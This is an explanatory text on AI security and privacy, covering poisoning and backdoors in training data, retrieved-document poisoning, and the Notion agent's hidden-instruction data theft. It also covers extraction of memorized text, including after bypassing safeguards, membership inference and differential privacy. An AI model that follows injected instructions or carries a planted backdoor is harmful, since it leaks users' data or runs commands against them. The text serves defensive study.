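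*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) extends integrity to the input data, the model and the output, and counts merely incorrect answers as integrity failures. In the usual security sense, integrity fails only when someone changes something without permission, so a model that gets a sum wrong without any tampering has made a mistake but has not lost integrity.

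### Stored records

In February 2026, Taimur Khan, a tech entrepreneur, found 16 vulnerabilities, six of them critical, in an education app built with Lovable. Lovable was featuring the app on its Discover page, where it had more than 100,000 views, according to The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days*. The app held 18,697 user records, including 4,538 student accounts from institutions such as UC Berkeley and UC Davis.

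This app checked who was asking, unlike the databases whose owners had forgotten row-level security, but its check was backwards. It gave anonymous visitors full access and blocked people who had signed in. TechRadar's *Vibe coding service Lovable accused of hosting malware-ridden apps* reports that anyone could view all the user data, delete accounts, change credit balances, send bulk emails, and reach courses and grade submissions. Deleting accounts and changing balances are integrity failures, even if visitors who reached grade submissions could not change the grades. The same error broke confidentiality, because strangers could read the records, and availability, because signed-in users could not.

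Khan wrote that the error might have gone unnoticed for lack of proper review. A tester with one account and one signed-out browser could have found it in minutes. Lovable pointed to its security scan and left it to the developer to act on the results.

An altered record can harm people when a person or system relies on it. A teacher who finds no coursework under a student's name may conclude that the student never handed it in. The pharmacy's chatbot draws only on the customer's record and what she types for information about her prescriptions. If the lithium disappears from her record and she asks only whether she can take ibuprofen, the chatbot lacks the information it needs to warn her about combining the two.

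A company can't recall a stolen record, but it can restore an altered one from a backup if it notices the alteration. That can be hard, because a wrong dose looks much like a right one. The company also has to know which entries are bad, because restoring the whole database would erase genuine prescriptions added since the backup. A log of every change, stored where the person making the changes can't edit it, helps with both problems.

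### Training data

A false prescription record misleads the chatbot about one customer, while false training data can affect everyone who uses the model. Developers train large models on more public web text than anyone could read, and anybody can publish on the web. In data poisoning, an attacker publishes material there to teach a model something false or harmful. Researchers have mostly studied backdoors, in which the model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger the attacker chose, such as an odd phrase. Ordinary tests don't contain the trigger, so a model with a backdoor can pass them.

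Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) showed in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attacker does not need to control a fixed share of the training data to plant at least one simple backdoor. Earlier studies had assumed that a fixed share was necessary, for example 0.1 percent, which for a large model would be a great deal of text. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. Each document contained some ordinary text, then the trigger, then gibberish. A model that had learned the backdoor would write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input.

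The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The team measured the attack's success by the increase in perplexity, which is roughly how unpredictable a piece of text is to a language model. An increase of 50 after the trigger indicates visibly degraded text, and the poisoned models showed increases of more than 200. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens (words or parts of words) out of 260 billion, or 0.00016 percent. At the 0.1 percent that earlier researchers assumed, the attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of that length.

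A backdoor that makes a model write gibberish after a secret phrase is more a nuisance than a danger. The researchers chose it partly because they could measure it without further training. They found a similar pattern when they poisoned the fine-tuning of existing chat models so that a trigger made the models comply with harmful requests. But they did not test whether a backdoor planted in the original training survives the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, more training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

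Two teams took up the question of survival in 2026, with different results. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, first asked how much planted text would reach a training set at all. They considered public comment sections, where strangers can add text to pages they don't own, and simulated the comments so as not to post on real sites. Their estimate multiplies three probabilities:

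P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

About 0.13 percent of crawled pages could therefore carry a planted comment into the data. That is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in the collection studied.

Graf and colleagues then trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favored one company over a competitor, such as Pfizer over Moderna. At the highest dose of this text, the largest model preferred that company in 71.5 percent of test pairs, compared with 52.5 percent for a clean model. After instruction tuning on clean data, the difference fell to less than three percentage points.

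The backdoors in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lasted much better. The researchers poisoned 0.1 percent of the training text for models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then trained each one on clean data to be an agent that runs commands on a computer. With the more effective of two kinds of trigger, the largest agent produced a harmful command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 percent of test prompts, and the smallest did so on 13.1 percent. With the less effective trigger, the largest agent did so on only 10.5 percent. The agents performed as well as unpoisoned ones on clean input, so a test of their abilities would not have revealed the backdoors.

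These results may be compatible. A general preference for one company shows up in ordinary answers, which instruction tuning reshapes. A backdoor stays inactive during later training that never includes its trigger, so that training may not remove it. Hu and colleagues' results also suggest that 250 poisoned documents may not always be enough. When they used the weaker trigger and cut the number of poisoned documents to 2,500, the agent produced the command on only 1.4 percent of prompts, although they had the resources for just one training run at that level. More complicated behavior probably requires more poisoned documents.

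Diluting suspicious fine-tuning data with clean data can create a backdoor. In the experiments in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), poisoned examples had little or no effect alone but produced a backdoor once the researchers added clean examples of the same kind. In one case, the examples were lists of numbers and the planted trait was answering in German. The proposed explanation is that a model trained only on poisoned lists associates the trait with the task of listing numbers, while adding clean lists without the trigger teaches it to associate the trait with the trigger. A developer could therefore test a suspect batch by itself, find it harmless, and then create the backdoor by mixing it with clean data.

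Some people already publish corrupted text on purpose. Opponents of AI scraping run "tarpits", which waste a crawler's time with endless generated pages, and services that supply subtly wrong text and code. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 564 distinct documents from such tools in Common Crawl and one tarpit page in FineWeb, a released training set. They judged that two thirds of the code samples from one poisoning service contained invented facts, misused functions or broken logic. Yet 93.6 percent of the samples passed a public filtering process for code, nearly the same share as real code (95.0 percent), because the filters check the format and not whether the content is correct.

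None of this proves that a commercial model has been damaged. But it is harder to call this kind of corruption "unauthorized", because a site owner is entitled to put nonsense on her own pages, and the AI company chose to copy them, perhaps against her wishes. The company's remedy is to be more careful about where its data comes from.

Poisoned training data is particularly harmful to the people it describes. If an attacker plants pages accusing a named doctor of malpractice, a model trained on them might repeat the accusation to anyone who asks about her, with no link to the source. She can't have the developer correct one row, because the accusation is spread across the model's parameters. Graf and colleagues note that fixing poisoned pretraining data may mean retraining the model from scratch.

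### Retrieved documents

Changing a document that the chatbot looks up is usually easier than changing the model. One document can be enough, and it takes effect as soon as the search system includes it. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, list poisoned document collections, out-of-date documents, and memories that mix up one user with another as weaknesses of these systems.

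If the lithium leaflet loses its ibuprofen warning, every customer who asks about the combination is at risk until someone restores the warning. A false letter in one customer's file affects only the answers about her, but its effect can last longer. Some assistants keep notes about a user between conversations. If the chatbot reads the letter and notes that she has stopped taking lithium, the note will still be wrong after someone corrects the letter.

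Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend restricting retrieval to approved sources, labeling passages with their origin, checking that documents are current, and keeping users' memories separate. Labels help staff trace a bad answer and remove its source, but they can't show that a passage is true. An approved source can also be out of date even if no one has tampered with it.

### Instructions hidden in data

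Retrieved text can also change what the system does, because it reaches the model in the same prompt as the pharmacy's standing instructions. Developers can mark the separate parts and train the model to give the pharmacy's instructions priority, but the model still processes the whole prompt as one sequence of tokens, and any part can affect its output. Language models have no separation as firm as the one available in databases, where a well-designed program sends commands and a customer's name separately, so the database doesn't run a name that looks like a command.

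A rule that a model must ignore all instructions in documents would not work well. Someone who asks a model to fill in a form according to the notes on the back wants it to follow those notes. The model has to identify which instructions the user would endorse, and an attacker can write text that causes it to make an error.

This attack is called prompt injection. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang distinguish it from jailbreaking, in which someone gets a model to break its safety rules. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts text in an email, web page or file for someone else's assistant to read, rather than sending it to the model directly.

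Notion, which makes software for notes and shared documents, introduced AI agents in version 3.0 in September 2025. Schneier on Security's *Abusing Notion’s AI Agent for Data Theft* describes how an attacker could use them to steal data. The attacker hides instructions in a PDF as white text on a white background, so an employee who opens the file would not notice them. The agent reads the hidden text, collects confidential information about the company's clients and sends it in a web request to an address the attacker controls.

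The agent has permission for every action in this attack. It can read the client list because the employee can, and it can search the web because Notion gave it that tool. The attacker corrupts the agent's instructions, an integrity failure, and the agent then uses its legitimate access to disclose the client list, a confidentiality failure. Security engineers call such a program a "confused deputy" because it uses someone else's authority on behalf of the wrong person.

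Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent's combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Removing any one of the three blocks this kind of theft, though an agent that can't send anything out might still be tricked into corrupting the client list. But people want agents largely because they combine all three.

In September 2025 Schneier thought that no AI agent was secure against these attacks. The 2026 survey by Hashemi Natanzi and Tang is less pessimistic in tone, but still lists defenses against prompt injection, and ways of combining them, as open problems. Filters that look for suspicious wording are fragile because an attacker can switch language, script or encoding. Even a good filter can fail against repeated attempts. If it had a 95 percent chance of blocking each attempt, independently of the others,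 an attacker who tried 20 times would have a 64 percent chance of getting through at least once.

Developers therefore also try to limit what a misled agent can do. They can give it only the permissions the task needs, run it in an isolated environment, log its actions and require a person's approval for risky ones. The pharmacy could let its chatbot read only the signed-in customer's record and give it no way to send messages. Its server, which does not follow instructions in the prompt, would enforce both limits. Hu and colleagues favor similar controls against backdoors, because a harmful command has to run on a real machine, whatever triggered it. Villa and colleagues note that systems for restricting agents' permissions are still hard to compare because the field has no shared formal definition of what they should guarantee. Human approval can also fail, since an employee who has approved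 50 harmless requests in a morning may not read the next one closely.

### Outages, exhaustion and lost data

AI services are somewhat easier to exhaust than ordinary websites because each answer takes a lot of computation. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang mention floods of prompts, very long inputs, agents stuck in loops of expensive tool calls, and "denial of wallet", in which the attacker runs up the company's bill.

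Long conversations get expensive even when the user is honest. If an app resends the whole conversation every time and each turn adds *t* tokens, then *n* turns send

*t* + 2*t* + … + *nt* = *t* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2

tokens in all. A hundred turns come to 5,050*t*, about 50 times what the app would send if it transmitted each turn once. Discounts for repeated text can reduce the bill. A spending cap protects the company's money, but an attacker who uses up the cap shuts the chatbot down for everybody. Separate limits for each customer do less collateral damage, at least until the attacker opens hundreds of accounts.

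The large outages of November 2026 mostly had more ordinary causes. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes several of them. On November 11, Microsoft's email, workplace tools and AI assistant Copilot went down, and the company traced part of the problem to a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun deploying in the summer. Two days later, a malfunction in the Federal Aviation Administration's network stopped departures across the United States for more than four hours. JPMorgan Chase attributed payment delays on November 16 to a software bug, and an internal update disrupted Apple services the next day.

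Also on November 17, a network that the National Security Agency (NSA) uses for classified messages went offline. The agency said the outage occurred during "scheduled routine maintenance". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said on Fox News that organizations had been installing security patches since an October alert about flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. Some systems had not come back up as expected, he said, including at the NSA. The two accounts are compatible, since routine maintenance often includes patching, but only Clayton attributed the outage to security work.

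AI had helped to find the PHP flaws, and the number of patches has grown quickly. The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities that month, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. Experts told the newspaper that rushed patches can fail because they change core systems. But patching can't be blamed for every outage that month, because Microsoft didn't say what its network fix was for, and the US government said there was "zero" indication that the outages had a common or malicious cause.

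Longer testing can catch more faulty patches, but delaying installation has become more dangerous. A patch reveals the flaw it fixes, and Grantham-Philips and colleagues cite a Google report that criminals are using AI to work backwards from patches to those flaws. Anyone who waits a week to install a patch may be running software with a published weakness. An evening offline is usually a smaller risk than a theft for a database of psychiatric prescriptions, but the choice is harder for a network that keeps aircraft moving. Updating a few machines first, and keeping a tested way to reverse the change, reduces the risk of an outage without leaving every machine unpatched.

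Unlike an outage, data loss may be permanent. Someone who can delete the accounts in an app might also be able to delete its backups if the same credentials control both. Backups therefore need separate credentials, and the company has to practice restoring them because an untested backup may turn out to be incomplete when it is needed.

### Accuracy and access as privacy rights

Data protection law covers wrong and missing records, as well as the disclosure people often associate with privacy. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and gives people rights to obtain their data and have errors corrected. Its definition of a personal data breach includes accidental loss and alteration as well as disclosure.

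This is because other people make decisions about someone based on her record. The customer told the pharmacy about her lithium so that it could keep her safe, and leaving the drug off her record puts her at risk even if nobody else ever sees the record. A false entry can be worse than a leak of the truth. If her file wrongly lists an addiction, a doctor may refuse her painkillers she needs, and she may never learn why.

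Accuracy and integrity overlap but are different. Security protects a correct record from unauthorized changes, but it doesn't ensure that authorized users enter the right information. If a pharmacist who is allowed to edit the record types 40 instead of 400, the record is inaccurate even though no security control has failed.

The customer is often the person best placed to notice the error, so the right to correct data depends on the right to see it. To see her data, she needs a working service that can recognize her and still has her record. The education app's inverted check showed students' data to strangers and could refuse it to the students. A four-hour outage only delays her request, but if the pharmacy has permanently lost her record, she cannot check what it contained or prove that an earlier decision about her relied on a mistake.

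## What a trained model can reveal about the people in its data

Suppose the pharmacy trains its next model on old conversations, including the lithium question. Row-level security still protects the database, but the training program had permission to read every row, and it turned them all into one set of parameters with no rows, account numbers or owners. The server can still check which customer is asking, but it can't restrict the model to the parameters that came from her data, because no parameters came from her data alone.

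The model is in effect a very lossy second copy of the data. Most messages affect its parameters only slightly, but the model retains a few almost word for word. Anyone with access to the chatbot can query this copy. If the customer deletes her question from the database, the model does not change.

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that leaks from a model's parameters and leaks from a document store need different defenses. Reducing memorization won't stop a search system from fetching the wrong customer's file. That takes an access rule on the file, which won't stop the model from repeating text it has memorized. The pharmacy therefore has a good reason to keep personal records in the database and look them up when the chatbot needs them, instead of training the model on them.

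OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Privacy* lists several ways attackers can learn about training data from a trained model. They may recover passages from it, reconstruct typical inputs (model inversion), or determine whether the data included a particular record (membership inference). Most of the evidence here on language models concerns recovering passages and membership inference.

### How a model memorizes

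A language model learns by predicting the next token in its training text. After each batch, the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. General patterns are enough to predict most text, such as "day" after "twice a", but not the last four digits of a stranger's phone number. The model can make those digits probable only by storing something specific to them in its parameters, and training reinforces it each time the number appears again.

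*On the Privacy of LLMs* (Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of repetition on seven models trained on the Pile, a public collection of text that includes emails from the energy company Enron. Across 63 test runs, the models reproduced only 3 of the 1,806 email addresses that occurred once in the data, but 1,191 (27 percent) of the 4,422 that occurred at least 50 times. The rate hardly changed up to 13 occurrences and then climbed steeply. An address in an email signature can easily occur more than 13 times, because every message and quoted reply repeats it.

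A model's size also affects how much it leaks. Four of the models had the same design and were trained on the same data in the same order. The one with 160 million parameters produced an average of 6 real addresses in 5,000 attempts, and the one with 1.4 billion produced 263. The larger model was about nine times the size and leaked about 40 times as many addresses.

### How researchers measure extraction

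Researchers commonly test for memorization in two ways. In the first, they give the model the text that came before a passage in its training data and check whether it continues with the exact passage. If it does, the passage is called "discoverable". In the second, they act as an attacker who doesn't have the training data, collect large amounts of the model's output, and check how much of it is copied from the training data. Text recovered this way is called "extractable". The second test is harder to run but closer to what a real attacker could do.

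Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, compared the memorized passages an attack could extract with those an earlier test had discovered. They counted an output as memorized only if at least 50 consecutive tokens matched the training data. They chose that length by looking for accidental overlaps with news articles written after the data was collected. Apart from quotations, no overlap was longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that figure. On one open model with 6 billion parameters, the attack recovered 35 percent of the passages the earlier test had discovered, and some it had missed. The team estimated that verbatim training text took up about a tenth of this model's capacity.

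Because ChatGPT's training data is secret, researchers checked its output against nine terabytes of public web text. With ordinary prompts, it seemed to have memorized almost nothing. But one kind of prompt made it abandon its conversational style and produce training text about 150 times as often. For $200, the researchers extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. Of the outputs they checked for personal details, 16.9 percent contained memorized ones, such as a real person's email signature with contact information.

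That attack worked only on the ChatGPT model of the time, and the team told OpenAI about it 90 days before publishing. Another of their results matters more for companies today. When the team gave ChatGPT the beginnings of 1,000 passages it had already reproduced, as in the standard test, it completed only 3.5 percent of them. A closely related OpenAI model without the conversational training completed 75 percent. That training had apparently hidden the memorized text without removing it, so a company that tests its chatbot only with ordinary requests may wrongly conclude that the model has memorized little.

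### Contact details

Recent work on personal data has mostly used small open models, because outsiders can check their output against the training data. For *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) manually collected 483 real email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses from the Pile. Given up to 80 tokens of the preceding text, a model with 6.9 billion parameters reproduced 13.6 percent of these items exactly, and even one with 160 million parameters reproduced 2.7 percent. The models reproduced email addresses far more often than phone numbers.

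An attacker may be able to extract personal data from a model without knowing the text that preceded it in the training data. When Makhlouf and colleagues used prompts that contained nothing from any real email, their largest model produced an average of 374 real Enron addresses per 5,000 attempts. Prompts with the opening words of real emails produced only slightly more, 413.

Models also invent many email addresses. In another of these tests, a model wrote 1,632 different strings that looked like email addresses, but only 27 of them were in the Enron data. A study that counts every such string as a leak will therefore greatly exaggerate the problem. An attacker also has to work out which addresses are real, though emailing all of them takes little effort.

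In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that most reported leaks of personal data are guesses based on clues in the prompt. If a prompt contains someone's full name, a model can often complete a Gmail address made from that name without ever having seen it. The team tested models in 32 languages and measured how much of each answer was already in the prompt. The overlap averaged 90 percent for email addresses their largest model got right and 50 percent for those it got wrong. For some of the "leaked" phone numbers, the prompt contained a fax number that differed by a digit or two. When the team excluded prompts with such clues, the success rate fell almost to zero.

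This is a strong objection to many published leak rates, but it doesn't explain all the results. Makhlouf and colleagues found the same pattern in phone numbers as in email addresses, recovering 1.4 percent of the numbers that occurred once and 26.3 percent of those that occurred at least 46 times. There is no obvious reason why frequent phone numbers would be so much easier to guess. The two teams also used different data, and the Enron emails repeat the same people's details unusually often. Most likely, models rarely memorize contact details that appear only a few times in their training data and often memorize those that appear dozens of times. A correct guess can also harm the address's owner, although removing her details from the training data wouldn't prevent it.

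None of these findings show how often a model would reproduce the lithium question. Researchers study contact details partly because software can recognize them by their format. *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII* (2026), which covers email addresses, phone numbers and Twitter handles, warns against applying its results to health or financial information. A sentence about a medicine may be safer than a signature because it is repeated less often. But the pharmacy would probably add its conversations during post-training, a later stage of training, and *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) reports that open models can reproduce examples from that stage word for word or nearly so.

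### Famous books

The most striking extraction results concern books. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening of a book and repeatedly asked it to continue. They counted only long passages that matched the book almost exactly.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 95.8 percent of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* after researchers bypassed its safeguards. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 produced 76.8 and 70.3 percent without any bypass. GPT-4.1 stopped after the first chapter, at 4 percent. These figures are from each model's best run on one book, so they don't fairly rank the four companies. Most of the experiments, which covered eleven books still in copyright, recovered 10 percent or less.

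These results show that a commercial model can memorize a very long text and that its safeguards may not stop people from extracting it. They don't imply that the model has memorized a customer's private message. The team mainly chose books that another model was already known to have memorized heavily, and people have copied and quoted *Harry Potter* all over the web. A message that one customer typed once would appear far less often in training data.

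Memorization may also get more attention than it deserves. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, divide privacy incidents involving language models into five kinds, of which leaks of training data are only one. They reviewed 1,322 research papers and found that 92 percent dealt with either memorization or cryptographic protection of chats. The number of papers doesn't measure harm, but the open databases in AI apps have exposed whole conversations, and reading those takes much less effort than any of these attacks.

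### Guessing who was in the data

A model can reveal something about a person without reproducing a word she wrote. If a psychiatric clinic trains a model on its patients' letters, anyone who learns from the model that her letter was in the training data also learns that she was a patient.

Researchers treat membership inference as a guessing game. Someone flips a coin to decide whether to include a given record in the training data, then trains the model. The attacker gets the record and access to the model, and has to guess whether the record was included. A model usually assigns higher probability to text it has trained on, so the attacker checks whether it predicts the record unusually well. This is difficult because some text is easy to predict even if the model hasn't trained on it.

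An attack's danger is better measured by its true positive rate (the share of members it identifies) at a very low false positive rate (the share of non-members it mistakes for members) than by its share of correct guesses. Suppose an attack identifies 1 percent of the members with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else. It is right only about half the time, but it seriously compromises the privacy of the people in that 1 percent.

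False positives matter because most people aren't in any particular dataset. Suppose an attacker has a list of a million people, of whom 1,000 were patients at the clinic. An attack that catches half of the patients and wrongly flags 10 percent of everyone else would flag 500 patients and 99,900 other people, so the results would be almost useless to a blackmailer. An attack that catches a tenth of the patients but wrongly flags 0.01 percent of everyone else would flag 100 patients and about 100 other people, so about half of the people it flagged would be patients.

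*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) tests one of the strongest known attacks on language models. The attacker trains many reference models on random halves of a pool of text, so about half of the models are trained on any given text. The attacker then compares how well the models trained on a text predict it with how well the others do, and checks which group the target model resembles. The team trained more than 4,000 models with up to about a billion parameters and used 128 reference models for most attacks, a scale that few real attackers could afford.

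The study's main measure was the AUC, the probability that the attack gives a randomly chosen member a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5. For models trained realistically, with one pass through an amount of data suited to the model's size, the AUC stayed below 0.7, and for the largest model it was 0.553. More passes made the models more vulnerable. With ten passes, the AUC for a model of 140 million parameters rose from 0.573 to 0.797. The single-pass results are therefore little reassurance for a company that trains repeatedly on a small set of its own records.

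The AUC averages over all false positive rates, including ones too high to be useful to an attacker. The team also plotted true positives at low false positive rates, and another of their results shows roughly how the attack performs there. It did better than chance, but even among the 1,000 texts it rated most likely to be members, 287 were non-members. The pool held about 7 million members and 7 million non-members, so at this cutoff the attack correctly identified roughly 0.01 percent of members (713 texts) and wrongly flagged 0.004 percent of non-members.

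None of the 713 texts was practical to extract. Even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts to reach a 90 percent chance of success. Membership inference and extraction therefore measure somewhat different things, so a company that has tested for one still needs to test for the other.

### Differential privacy

Developers can remove personal details and duplicates before training, but both methods are imperfect, and neither sets a limit on what the finished model can reveal. Subramani and colleagues flagged about 1.3 million US-style phone numbers in the Pile and estimated that only about 280,000 were real. Nasr and colleagues found that removing duplicate documents only slightly reduced the total amount of extractable text.

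Differential privacy does set such a limit. A training method *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one record, and any set *S* of possible results,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ.

The training has to involve randomness, so that the same data could produce many different models. Adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. An attacker who sees the finished model therefore learns little about whether that record was in the data.

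*Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) calls ε the privacy budget. A smaller ε gives stronger protection but requires more noise. Developers usually set δ well below one divided by the number of people in the data, because a method that published one random person's file would satisfy the definition with δ equal to that fraction.

Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the lithium question was in the training data. His odds are 1 to 1. By Bayes' rule, he should multiply those odds by how much more probable the model he sees would be with the question in the data than without it. If δ is negligible, that factor can't exceed e^ε, so his confidence can't exceed

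e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

With an ε of 1, e^ε is about 2.72, and the cap is 2.72 / 3.72, or about 73 percent. With an ε of 8, e^ε is about 2,981, and the cap is about 99.97 percent. The cap also depends on what he believed beforehand:

| ε | Cap if he started at 50% | Cap if he started at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 88% | 6.9% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 96.8% |

These are upper limits, and real attackers usually fall far short of them. Hayes and colleagues' attack did poorly even on models trained without differential privacy, where the limit is 100 percent. An ε of 8 may therefore protect people quite well in practice, but the mathematical guarantee is very weak.

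Nobody can weaken the guarantee by analyzing the finished model unless they go back to the data. If a company uses the same data several times, it can add up the privacy losses to track the total. But the guarantee doesn't stop a model from learning that doctors prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder, so people can still draw conclusions about someone whose records were never in the data.

### Training with noise

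The usual way to train a model with differential privacy changes two steps of ordinary training. For each example in a batch, the program computes a gradient, a list of the adjustments that would make the model predict that example better. It then clips the gradient: if the list is larger overall than a fixed limit *C*, the program scales it down to *C*. This stops a single strange example from having a large effect. Next, the program adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise in proportion to *C*, and uses the result to update the parameters:

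update ∝ Σ clip(*gᵢ*, *C*) + noise of standard deviation σ*C*.

The noise is large enough to hide any one example but small compared with what thousands of examples have in common. The model can therefore learn the rules of English grammar without learning a typo from one message.

Google used this method to train VaultGemma, a model with a billion parameters. Google's report, *VaultGemma* (2025), describes the model as the largest openly released one trained with differential privacy from the start. Each update combined about 518,000 sequences of text, and σ was about 0.61, so the noise was somewhat smaller than a single sequence's maximum contribution. After 100,000 updates, the guarantee was ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

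Google tested the model on about a million passages from its training data, giving it 50 tokens from each and checking whether it produced the next 50. Google found no exact or approximate copies, whereas every earlier Gemma model without differential privacy had produced some.

This protection greatly reduced VaultGemma's quality. Google judged it about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier. The scores below are percentages on tests of school science (ARC-Easy), choosing a sensible ending to a passage (HellaSwag) and general knowledge (TriviaQA).

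| Model | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | 51.8 | 39.1 | 11.2 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion, no differential privacy | 71.3 | 61.0 | 39.8 |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion, from 2019 | 51.1 | 47.9 | 6.0 |

General knowledge suffered the most, which makes sense. Some facts appear in only a few documents, as private details do, so the training program treats the two much alike.

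Later work suggests that such models also make more false statements. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on Wikipedia articles, asked it to write articles on the same topics, and checked the claims. For articles on AI, 37.7 percent of the claims were correct after ordinary training, 33.8 percent after private training with an ε of 16, and 31.6 percent with an ε of 8. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 32.9 percent. So at an ε of 8, which gives a very weak formal guarantee, fine-tuning produced no measurable gain in accuracy on these topics. Accuracy on science articles fell less, from 56.1 percent to about 53.5 percent.

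The team found that a private model replaced rare facts with wrong ones, rather than leaving them out as they had expected it might. A fact had to recur several times before a private model learned it at all. This would be a serious problem for the pharmacy if it relied on training to teach its model about rare drug interactions, though it could look those up in leaflets instead. Private fine-tuning did not noticeably damage what the model had learned earlier.

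Many developers are likely to use differential privacy when fine-tuning, because fine-tuning costs far less than training a whole model. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026), for example, applies the technique to a model that suggests code to programmers and learns from their private projects. The VaultGemma team warns that private fine-tuning protects only the fine-tuning data. If the original model had memorized someone's address, private fine-tuning doesn't erase it, and calling the result "private" could mislead people.

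*PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) objects that the method protects against an attacker who has the model's parameters, while most users see only a chatbot's answers. So a company that never releases its model may be using more protection than it needs, and could add noise to the answers instead. That argument is reasonable as long as nobody steals the model.

### Whose data the guarantee covers

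An ε means little without a definition of "one record". In VaultGemma's guarantee, one record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. Each copy of a repeated document in the training data counts separately, and Google's sampling could include a document up to seven times.

The simplest rule turns a guarantee of ε for one record into *k* × ε for *k* records. Someone whose phone number appears in four VaultGemma sequences has an ε of 8 instead of 2, which raises the cap on an attacker's confidence from 88 to 99.97 percent. With seven copies, ε is 14, which is hardly a guarantee. Because models memorize repeated text, the people whose details appear most often need the most protection, but they get the weakest guarantee.

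Other methods have the same problem. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) says that its guarantee "protects one prompt, not one person". A customer who asks the pharmacy's chatbot fifty questions would get much less protection than one who asks only one. For confidential uses, the paper recommends a per-user guarantee, which covers everything one person contributed.

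*How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to making artificial datasets with differential privacy, notes that protecting each user can still fail to keep a secret. If the customer, her sister and her husband all mention her diagnosis to the chatbot, the guarantee covers each person's messages separately, but the diagnosis appears in all three people's data. Ideally, the unit of protection would be the secret itself, but a developer would then have to recognize every mention of the same secret in billions of sentences, which is hardly practical at present.

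### Is a model personal data?

If a model can reproduce a person's phone number, the law may have to treat the model itself as personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, concluded in Opinion 28/2024 in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set is insignificant, and so is the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, even by accident. Regulators have to judge each model separately, considering all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to get the data.

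In July 2024, the Hamburg data protection authority had argued instead that a language model doesn't store personal data, because its parameters hold only relationships between fragments of words. In a footnote to the VaultGemma report, Google similarly denies that a model contains a copy of its training data and says that it can only generate some of that data in certain cases. This is a fair description of the file, since nobody can open it and find a list of names, but it makes little difference to a person whose email signature is extracted in a $200 attack.

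The Board's approach fits the evidence better, because memorization varies widely with repetition, model size and training method. Under its test, a model that reproduces a quarter of frequently repeated addresses would be hard to classify as anonymous. The case for a model like VaultGemma is much stronger, but its guarantee applies to each sequence, so it doesn't establish anonymity for people who appear in many. A developer that has tested its model only with ordinary requests has little evidence either way.

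In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that data with names replaced by codes is not necessarily personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying the people. By analogy, a model might be personal data for its developer, who has the training set, but not for a company that downloads it. The analogy fails if the model outputs names, since the recipient can then identify people from the output.

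The other ruling, *GEMA v. OpenAI*, concerns copyright. According to Ahmed and colleagues, a German court found that text memorized in a model and text the model outputs can both be infringing copies. The decision was under appeal when they wrote, and it doesn't interpret data protection law. Still, a court that accepts that a model can contain song lyrics may find it hard to deny that the same model can contain personal information, such as an address.

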